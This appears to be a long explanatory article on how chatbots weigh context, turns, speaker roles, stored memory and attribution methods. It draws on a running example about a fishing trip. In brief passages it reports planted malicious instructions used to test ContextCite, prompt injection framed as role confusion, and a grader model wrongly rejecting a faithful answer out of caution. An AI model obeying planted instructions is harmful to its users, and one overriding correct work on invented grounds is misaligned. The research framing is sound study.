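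In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) studied the effect of the task more systematically by keeping the disputed fact the same and changing what the model had to do with it. They first asked each model about a fact in several ways and kept the questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. One question was about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, and the answer learned in training was fishing.

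They then supplied a passage that agreed with the model, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. One plausible passage said that many of the residents worked in fields such as IT and medicine. An implausible one, on another topic, said that a dance party had made the grooves on a moon of Mars. Depending on the task, the model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from its own knowledge, or report both views.

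Contradictions had little effect on copying. When models had to answer only from the passage, they did worse if it contradicted their training knowledge, so some of that knowledge still influenced their answers. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its knowledge. Plausible contradictions did the most harm when the task was to ignore the passage and answer only from training knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy on that task was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

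Sun and colleagues report that the same pattern held when they made the instructions more or less forceful, but their detailed results for Mistral-7B don't entirely support this. On passage-only questions in that test, the model scored higher when the passage contradicted its training than when the passage agreed with it.

Next, they added a short rationale to the plausible passages, explaining why the contradicting answer was right. For Kodimunai, the rationale was that education had improved and nearby cities offered other jobs. The table shows accuracy for four of the models, first without the rationale and then with it.

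| Model | Answer only from the passage | Answer only from own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5%, 42.2% | 18.4%, 6.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9%, 47.2% | 11.9%, 7.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0%, 20.2% | 31.6%, 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2%, 57.4% | 48.5%, 28.1% |

Rationales made most of the models rely more on the passage, which improved their answers when they were supposed to use it but worsened them when they weren't. Repeating the passage until it was about as long as the version with a rationale also improved answers to passage-only questions, and it worsened answers from the models' own knowledge less than rationales did.

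In the fishing chat, the user might explain that Ana's parents named him after his grandmother. That should make "bucket" more likely in reply to "What should I fetch?". If the user then asked whether Ana is usually a man's name, the same explanation could make the chatbot more likely to answer wrongly.

Training knowledge can also distort the results when another model checks a chatbot's answers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers against a reference answer on 50 examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, and the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer because the passage it was based on gave dangerous advice about toothache, even though the answer followed the passage correctly. A model grading the fishing chat might similarly mark "the bucket" as wrong because Ana is usually a woman's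 name.

### Asking for reasons can change the answer

The rationales in *Task Matters* were part of the passage, and Sun and colleagues did not test what happens when a user asks the model for its own reasons. Their results still suggest that such a request could affect the answer, because anything a model writes becomes part of its context.

If the user asks the chatbot to explain who "she" is before it says what to fetch, it might write, "Tom is a woman in this story, so she is Tom." Repeating the user's line just before the answer should strengthen the effect of the context. But the chatbot might also begin, "Ana took the net," and the rest of the reply would then assume the wrong person. In both cases, the explanation helps produce the answer it is supposed to explain, and the chatbot might have answered differently without it.

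The closest evidence comes from another of Jeripity Venkata's experiments, in which the models answered each question from their own knowledge before seeing the false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then followed the sentence 85.1% of the time instead of 99.1%, and GPT-5.5 84.0% instead of 98.4%. Having already answered apparently made the models less likely to follow a sentence that contradicted them. But the later prompt also contained the words "New source disagrees", which may account for some of the drop. The models' earlier statements were also answers rather than reasons.

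The timing of the request matters because a model processes text from left to right. If the user asks for reasons in the same message as the question, the request comes before the answer and can influence it, even if the chatbot gives its reasons last. If the user asks why only after the chatbot has answered "the bucket", the request can't affect the computation that produced that answer.

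## How turns, speakers and unsaid details are taken into account

If a user writes "In this story Ana is a man", the chatbot should treat Ana as a man, even though it learned in training that Ana is usually a woman's name, because the user decides what happens in the story. The same sentence should count for less if the chatbot wrote it earlier as a guess, and for nothing if the user only asked for it to be translated into French. So the model needs to represent who wrote a sentence and what the writer was using it for.

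### The same words from different speakers

The meaning of "Answer in one word" depends on where it appears. In a system message, which the product's developer usually writes, it is an instruction for the whole conversation. In a user's message, it is a request. In one of the chatbot's own earlier replies, it was probably addressed to the user, perhaps as part of a quiz. Role markers distinguish these three cases, but they don't mark quotations within a message. If the user writes that Ana's note reads "Answer in one word", the model has to rely on the quotation marks and the word "note" to recognize the quotation.

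A system message also comes first, so every later vector can use information from it. If the system message in the fishing chat said that the chatbot served a mortgage lender's customers, that information would be available at the word "bank" and would weigh against the riverside meaning suggested by "fishing".

To isolate the effect of the markers, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 open models the same short descriptions as an assistant, user or system message. The descriptions contained no "I", no "you" and no instructions, so their wording gave no hint of who had written them. The researchers then measured the distances D between the model's vectors for the three versions, and calculated a ratio for the assistant's version:

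R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

The letters A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system. In a made-up example where the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 5 from each, R_A would be 0.4. If all three were equally far apart, it would be 1. The researchers calculated similar ratios for the other two roles. They counted a layer as singling out the assistant's messages if R_A was the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of test texts.

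Thirteen of the models had such a layer beyond the first third of the network. The other 12 still produced different vectors for the three roles, but the assistant's vector was no more distinct than the other two.

The researchers also asked each model who had written the message. Only seven models, all among the 13, recognised the assistant's messages as their own, meaning they answered "you" for these messages at least 10 percentage points more often than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. Scores on a science benchmark had almost no relation to how well a model told its own words from the user's.

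Li and colleagues then edited the vectors of six models. At each layer, they took the eight directions that best separated the assistant version from the user version, and replaced the assistant's values along those directions with the user's. The models almost stopped claiming to have written their own messages. The reverse edit made them claim to have written the user's messages, though in some models only slightly. After either edit, the models could still report the last number in the message and solve a multiplication problem.

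In a number game, this information mattered even though nobody asked about it. One message said that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should guess the number if the user wrote that message, and tell the user to guess if the assistant wrote it. In every model that could play the game, at least one of the two edits changed the model's role as predicted, and neither had the opposite effect. In the fishing chat, a model would need the same information if the user asked, "Why did you think it was a good day?"

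Small formatting details can matter a great deal. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. With reasoning switched off, removing this block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. Two OpenAI models, however, kept most of the effect without their extra tokens.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a model can internally treat text written in the style of one role as belonging to that role, even when the markers assign it to another. This is compatible with the findings on neutral descriptions, where the style didn't indicate a role.

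Chatbots also speak as other people. If the user asked the chatbot to play Ana, "I left it on the bank" would be Ana's statement, not a claim about the chatbot. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal features when it answered as itself, played a persona, and wrote a character in a story. The personas kept a core of features associated with the ordinary assistant, while the story characters lacked it. The model sometimes drifted into the mode typical of roleplay and stories without being asked.

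### What a model infers about the user

The user in the fishing chat never mentions their age, job or nationality, but their messages could contain clues. A reference to homework would suggest that the user is young, and spelling "colour" with a "u" would make it less likely that they are American. A model that has learned these associations can use them to adapt its reply, whether or not the user wants it to.

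In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues showed how to read and alter what a chatbot infers about its user. Researchers can read an inferred age, for example, by training a probe on vectors from conversations with users of different ages. They can change it by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its vectors, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their features for known and unknown names. If the direction points from "child" to "adult", this should make the model treat the user as older. If a user asks how to untangle a net and the chatbot's explanation becomes more technical after this change, the inferred age must affect the reply, because the user's words are the same. A probe alone could not show this effect, since it only reads the vectors.

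Chen and colleagues built a working dashboard around these methods and let participants use it while they chatted. They aimed for approximate accuracy, and compared the dashboard to early fuel gauges in cars, which fluctuated wildly with motion but still showed whether there was any fuel. A reading can be wrong because the model's representation of the user is inaccurate or because the probe decodes that representation incorrectly.

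What users state about themselves, by contrast, got no special treatment in the experiment on alternating turns by Bogdan and Lindsey.

### When the words imply a request

Someone who says "It's cold in here" to a person sitting by an open window probably wants the window closed, though the words only describe the temperature. The philosopher Paul Grice called a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature. On his account, listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. Everyone in the room can already feel the cold, so the speaker must have some purpose other than to inform, probably to get the listener to close the window. A speaker can cancel an implicature, unlike a literal meaning, without contradiction, for instance by adding "but I like it that way".

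A chatbot can't close the window, so the best interpretation depends on what else is in its context. If the system message describes a tool that controls the heating, the user may want the chatbot to turn it up. If the user is writing a play, the sentence may be a line of dialogue. Otherwise, the user may want advice on draughty rooms, or sympathy.

The fishing chat also depends on an implicature. The user writes, "She left it on the bank. What should I fetch?" They never state that the thing on the bank is the thing to fetch, but the first sentence would be irrelevant otherwise. A model that interpreted the two sentences separately could work out that "it" is the net and still ask the user what they needed.

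Tests of implicature often use indirect answers. If someone asks, "Are you coming fishing?" and the reply is "I have to work", the model should conclude that the answer is no. The title of an older study by Ruis and others (2023), cited in *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), gives its main finding: "Finetuning strategy matters for implicature resolution". The training that turns a base model into a chatbot therefore affects how well it infers implied meaning, as well as how polite it is.

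*Understand the Implication* (2025), which predates the current generation of chatbots, judged that models still struggled with ambiguous and implied meaning. It assembled about 66,200 examples to train models to reason explicitly about what a statement implies, and reports that the training also improved related skills, such as working out what a statement presupposes. Newer benchmarks, such as the bilingual *PILAPS* (2026), cover several kinds of implied meaning. Even a perfect score on yes-or-no questions would not show how a chatbot chooses between acting, advising and sympathising when a user says "It's cold in here".

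### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An implicature is something the user leaves unsaid but expects the listener to work out. Users also leave out details that nobody could work out, and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how adding details later affects a model's performance. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, later named it one of its outstanding papers.

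The researchers took 600 complete instructions and split each into pieces, or shards. One instruction was a school maths problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay will need to get ready, then reveals the other facts one at a time, ending with the melting. Another model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so it could respond if the chatbot asked a relevant question.

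Each of 15 models also received the original instruction in one message and, as a control, all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. The table shows scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
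| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came over several turns. With the bullet points, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because a model could make several attempts and get credit for the best one.

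The researchers ran each conversation ten times. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the problem, but their scores varied much more between runs.

Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the effect in both models tested. But Laban and colleagues note in the published version that these instructions were longer than average, so even half of one contained a lot of detail. Telling the model in the system message to expect incomplete requests improved scores by only about 1%.

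### Early guesses persist

Suppose a user tells the chatbot that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The chatbot may answer "three hours", which fits everything it has been told. Once the user mentions that 8 snowballs melt every hour, the right answer becomes five hours. But "three hours" and the reasoning that led to it are still in the context, and the model has to override both.

Laban and colleagues found several signs that models fail to do this. In the code and maths tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. This gap may exaggerate the harm of answering early. A correct answer ended the conversation, so if the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt would always have counted as late.

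Answers also grew longer over successive attempts, as if the models were patching old solutions instead of starting again. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction. In the summarising task, where users supplied new documents at each turn, models neglected the middle ones. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to those from the second or third.

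The best evidence that earlier text does harm comes from another experiment, in which the user ended the split conversation by repeating every requirement in one message. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6 over four tasks, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 when the list of requirements was the whole conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the text above it presumably lowered the score. Laban and colleagues advise users whose chat has gone wrong to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

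### How much do the chatbot's own replies contribute?

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations in which the instructions had arrived in pieces, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 over 2,973 conversations, and by 0.069 in a smaller sample. Replacing each reply with "Acknowledged", repeated to match the reply's original length, gave almost the same gain as in the smaller sample (0.068), so the benefit did not come from shortening the context. Some replies must have been useful, since removing them also removes correct intermediate work.

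The researchers then looked at 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction. They replaced one of the model's replies at a time and let it regenerate its later replies, leaving the user's messages unchanged. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements made no difference. The 63.7% figure probably overstates how often a particular reply caused the worse result, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and each one gave an unreliable model another chance to succeed.

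In ordinary conversations, a model often needs very little of what it wrote before. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) reduced all earlier assistant replies to one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange, and found that the answers were often about as good. One reason is that 36.4% of the user's messages made sense on their own. They also saw errors and invented facts spread from one reply to the next. In the fishing chat, the model should be able to interpret the user's last message without its own remark "That sounds like a good day out", but it could not do so without the user's first message.

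### Newer models and a different explanation

A press report, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, describes how Laban's team repeated the study on newer models. The drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The new figure compares the split conversation with the bullet points rather than the original instruction. If the old figure used the original instruction, the comparable drop in the first study would be about 36%, and the improvement would be smaller.

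Other recent results vary with the task. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% for its untrained baseline models. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where requests build on one another but are not fragments of a single instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Part of that decline may come from the grading, because the model that judged the answers was not given the evidence from earlier tool calls and could mistake correctly reused information for fabrication.

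Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem is a gap between what users intend and what models take them to want, not a lack of ability. The bullet-point results support this, because the same models could solve the same tasks when they had all the pieces at once. The training experiment in *Found in Conversation* also supports it. Training recovered 75–100% of the lost performance, although the smallest model became somewhat worse at single messages. But unclear intentions can't fully explain GPT-4o's score of 76.6 after the user had restated every requirement.

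### Asking instead of guessing

A chatbot could avoid many early guesses by asking a question. The models Laban and colleagues tested seldom did so in the database and tool-calling tasks, where they usually attempted a complete answer on the first turn, when the user had given only the general aim. In the split version of Jay's problem, a better first reply would be to ask how many snowballs he needs and how fast he can make them.

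*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and chatbots establish that they understand each other, which linguists call grounding. In a sample of 30 conversations, only 7 of the 108 labelled acts were clarifications, compared with 21 cases of what the researchers call overcontinuing. These counts are only a rough guide to how often chatbots ask for clarification, because the sample was used to check an automatic labelling method and the published counts don't separate the user's acts from the chatbot's.

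They also built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 tasks. About a quarter of the tasks require resolving an ambiguity, and another quarter require no grounding step. The second group matters because a chatbot that questioned every message would be exhausting to use. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much trouble a mistake would cause. In the fishing chat, "the net" is a fairly safe guess. If the user had gone fishing with two women, asking "Do you mean Ana?" would take a few seconds, while a wrong guess could mean a second walk to the river.

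### Long histories, summaries and stored notes

All the conversations in Laban and colleagues' study fitted within 20,000 tokens, so lack of space did not cause the models to get lost. Chats that last for weeks also run short of space. *AgentMemBench* (2026) cites accuracy drops of 30–60% on an earlier benchmark, LongMemEval, as chat histories grew longer.

When a conversation no longer fits in the context, software often replaces the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) includes a typical prompt for this. The summary is meant to keep what the model has done, what comes next, and any lasting requests or preferences from the user. Specific details are more likely to disappear. *LANTERN* (2026) gives the example of a port number that is lost when the summary says only "configured the database". A summary of the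 fishing chat might similarly record only that two friends of the user went fishing. If the user then wrote, "She left it on the bank," the chatbot could no longer tell who had taken the net, though it might still guess that "it" was a net because nets go with fishing.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested Claude on a summary that compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about one thirty-seventh of their length. When asked about 20 of the facts, Claude answered 40% correctly and reported that the rest were missing. With only 20 questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If the summary had kept 40% of the facts, or 800, it would have had fewer than four characters for each, so some of the right answers may have come from regular patterns in the facts or from training knowledge. Claude's honesty about the gaps is reassuring, but it was asked for each fact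 directly, which makes a missing fact easier to notice than when a message refers to it only with a pronoun.

Repeated summaries lose more detail. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), only 36.3% of specific corrections, such as a note that a function doesn't exist and another should replace it, were kept. Each round cut the text to about a sixth of its length, and the remaining details then had to share space with a whole new conversation.

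As one remedy, *You don't need long context* (2026) proposes saving every message outside the context and letting the model search this record when it needs a detail. The model then has to start a search when one is needed, and the search has to find the right passage. A search for words matching "She left it on the bank" would probably miss "Ana took the net", because the two share no useful word.

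Other products store short notes about the user or the conversation. This uses fewer computing resources, but the software has to select what to note before the user asks a question. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) compared searching the full record with a store of facts that fade unless the system retrieves them. The results of the two methods matched on 1,473 of 1,985 questions, so the choice of method affected only about a quarter.

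Notes can also omit who said something. If the store contains only "Ana is a man", without the role marker from the original sentence, the model can't determine whether the user stated this or the chatbot guessed it.

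## How to test what a reading depended on

A user who suspects that the word "fishing" made the chatbot interpret a message as referring to a river can remove the word and ask again. This is the simplest form of input ablation, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal states. The user should ask in a new chat, because the old one still contains the original text and the chatbot's earlier answer. Any feature that stores notes about users should be off, because those notes could bring the same information into the new chat.

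The test question should have a different answer depending on how the chatbot read the message. For the word "bank", "Where should I look for it?" works better than "What should I fetch?", which has the same answer for either sense. The user can then count how many replies mention a river. In most chat apps, though, the chatbot writes a new reply to the first message each time the user repeats the test, and that reply can add a cue that the original conversation lacked, such as "That sounds like a lovely day by the river". A developer can avoid this by sending the model the whole conversation, including the original reply.

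Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so one answer per version proves little. Suppose the share of riverside answers is p₁ with the word "fishing" and p₂ without it. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is:

standard error = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

If the true shares are 95% and 90%, twenty runs of each version give a standard error of about 8 percentage points for the gap, which is only 5 points. It takes about 220 runs of each version for the gap to be twice its standard error. A fall from 95% to 40% would be obvious within twenty runs of each.

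### Deleting a word or replacing it

Deleting "fishing" leaves "Ana and Tom went", which is ungrammatical, and the chatbot may respond to the error. "Ana and Tom went out" removes the cue and keeps the sentence whole. "Ana and Tom went shopping" would be a poor choice because "shopping" introduces the idea of money, so any change in the answer could come from the new word instead of the missing one.

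A deletion can also change the correct answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. In the fishing chat, deleting "Ana took the net" would leave the bucket as the only object, so "fetch the bucket" could be a sensible reading of the new text.

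Substitutions are often more informative because the tester can predict a particular new answer. The answer should change from "the net" to "the bucket" if the user changes "she" to "he", or if Ana and Tom swap loads. A chatbot that answers "the net" every time is probably relying on the association between nets and fishing.

### Cues that can stand in for each other

Changing one cue at a time can miss what several cues do together. If R is a reading, C the context and S the part to delete, then:

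effect(S) = P(R | C) − P(R | C without S)

The table applies this to the riverside reading of "bank", with invented probabilities.

| Text the model receives | Probability of the riverside reading | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All cues | 0.95 | – |
| Without "fishing" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Without "net" and "bucket" | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Without any of the three words | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Removing both "fishing" and the equipment lowers the probability by 0.55, almost seven times the sum of the separate effects. The cues are redundant, so removing one has little effect while the other remains. Someone who tried only the separate deletions would wrongly conclude that neither cue mattered much.

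The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the joint effect among the cues. Each cue's share is its average contribution when the cues are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Gain from "fishing" | Gain from "net" and "bucket" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fishing" first | 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52 | 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 |
| Equipment first | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Average | 0.285 | 0.265 |

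The shares add up to 0.55, the full effect of the cues, and are nearly equal for "fishing" and the equipment. But they don't show how the cues combine. If the model had needed both cues, so that removing either one lowered the probability to 0.40, each share would have been 0.275. That is almost the same result, even though the cues would have combined in the opposite way, so anyone who reports Shapley shares should report the probabilities too.

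An exact calculation requires a result for every combination of cues. Ten cues have 1,024 combinations, and a long document has far too many to test.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to estimate scores for every sentence in a long context from a small number of random deletions. For each run, software keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability. The model doesn't write a new reply. The software records the probability p that the model would give the original reply, and converts it to log[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. It then fits a linear model:

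predicted score = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and w₁ is that sentence's attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. The fitted model, which needed only 32 runs, attributed the answer mostly to two sentences. A linear model worked well because deleting both sentences had roughly the same effect as adding together the effects of deleting each one separately. In theory, the number of runs needed grows with k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number of sentences. A text ten times as long would therefore need only about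 50% more runs if the same number of sentences mattered.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with attention weights, gradient-based measures, similarity of meaning, and deleting one sentence at a time. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat them all on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. The researchers also hid malicious instructions in documents to create cases where they knew what had caused the reply. In one set of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90. In another experiment, it attributed a refusal to summarise an article to a sentence about a man who had set himself on fire, instead of to the planted text. The model still refused when the researchers removed the planted text.

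The scores measure what caused a reply, which may differ from what supports it. If a sentence states something the model learned in training, the model may give the same answer without it, and the sentence will then get a low score even though it fully supports the answer. ContextCite also measures the probability of particular words, so a score can change while the reading stays the same. For example, deleting the chatbot's cheerful remark about the day out might make it write "You'll want the net" instead of "Fetch the net".

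Redundant cues can still make the linear model inaccurate. When fitted to the four invented probabilities for "bank", it predicts 0.53 for the text without any cues, but the true value is 0.40. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect larger errors when many sentences contain the same information. If any one of five sentences would be enough, random deletion removes all five in only one run out of 32 on average. The researchers suggest leaving a few runs out of the fitting and checking the model's predictions against them.

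The reply itself can cause another failure. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Ana left the net by the river. Fetch the net." The second sentence may seem not to depend on anything the user wrote, because the model can copy "net" from its own first sentence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found word-level scores useful, but the linear model predicted the effects of deleting words less well than those of deleting sentences, perhaps because words depend more strongly on each other. This matters for the fishing chat, where the important cues are single words.

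Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the results of deleting one part at a time. One of its techniques uses a smaller model to select the most promising parts, so the full model has fewer to test, but this loses some accuracy. ContextCite also has to fit a new linear model for every example. To avoid this, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses ablations to learn how attention weights can predict the effect of removing text.

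### The argument over attention weights

Attention weights would be a convenient shortcut because the model computes them anyway, but researchers were already arguing about whether they explain a model's output before today's chatbots existed. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) showed that attention often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that a completely different set of weights could often produce the same prediction.

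Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that the prediction often stayed the same. This result is weaker than it looks, because the test is another single deletion. If either of two words was enough for the prediction, removing the weight on one would change little, even if the model had used both.

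Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and proposed four tests. In one, they gave every word the same weight. On some datasets the model did about as well as before, so attention wasn't needed there and those datasets couldn't be used to settle the argument. In another test, they put one model's learned weights into a simpler model without recurrent layers. The simpler model performed better with these weights than when it learned its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models to make similar predictions with very different attention weights, and those weights did badly on this test. The learned weights therefore contained useful information about the words, even though other weights could give similar predictions.

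*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support. The debate mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A chatbot has many attention heads in many layers, and a head that attends to "net" may be copying information that came from "fishing". In the ContextCite experiments, average attention across all heads nearly matched ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Finding this difference required deleting parts of the context.

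### Tracing a path inside the model

Deleting "fishing" can show that the word affected the reply, but not the steps in between. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs to map those steps for one prompt at a time. They worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and studied an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To build a replacement model that is easier to interpret, they first trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the feed-forward steps using features instead of neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few features active at once, but it predicts what the feed-forward steps will add to the residual stream. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.

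With these features in place of the feed-forward steps, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as error terms, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. This guarantees that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features work as the original model does.

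The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t in the graph is:

contribution(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for riversides is active at the word "bank". A feature for fishing has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A feature for nets contributes 0.8 and an error term contributes 0.7, for a total of 3.5 (these numbers are again invented). The two named features account for 80% of the input. A full graph of contributions can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software removes the weaker ones, and researchers follow the largest back from the answer to the words of the prompt.

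This kind of graph usually explains the logit of a word in the reply, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses it to explain a linear probe's score at a chosen position. With a probe for the riverside sense of "bank", researchers could trace what raised the probe's score at that word, whether or not that sense affected the answer.

A graph is a hypothesis until an intervention in the original model confirms it. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, and the graph showed two main paths, one from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general and the other from the name to basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but had less effect on the other path, as expected from the graph.

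These tests are fairly easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions, and typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. In a broader check, a feature's influence on another feature in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing that feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors built up over later layers.

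Much of the computation also remains unexplained. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, paths from the prompt's words through identified features accounted for 61% of the influence on the output, and error terms supplied the rest. When a user asked Claude for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused. The graphs normally show only active features. If "fishing" had suppressed a feature for financial banks, the graph would omit that feature, even though its suppression might be an important part of the explanation.

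### Why a head attended to one word and not another

Fixing the attention weights hides the most important step in some prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model had copied that word. A graph of the fishing chat might similarly show that "net" in the reply came from "net" in the first message, but not why the heads had copied that word rather than "bucket".

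Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. If the vectors behind a query and a key are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

The directions dᵢ and dⱼ are features at the current and earlier positions, aᵢ and bⱼ are their activations, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to a word. In the Aunt Sally example, the heads responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other typical names for aunts.

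The method also gave a surprising result when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model didn't appear to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question.

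Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's attention heads to change its answer about Aunt Sally. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head starts attending to it instead. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they had to alter fewer than half as many.

The sum explains one word's score, but the word's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other words. A head may give "net" more weight mainly because something lowered the score of "bucket", and researchers still have to search for such effects by hand. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They separate the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, some of which encode binding.

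### Choosing a test

Most users can experiment only with the wording, because companies that run closed chatbots rarely let outsiders inspect or change internal states. For open-weight models, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs and a website for exploring them. The table also includes activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another.

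| Test | Access needed | Cost | What it can establish | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or replacing words | Ordinary chat | Tens of runs for large effects, hundreds for small ones | The answer depends on those words | Unnatural text, a pronoun that changes its referent, redundant cues |
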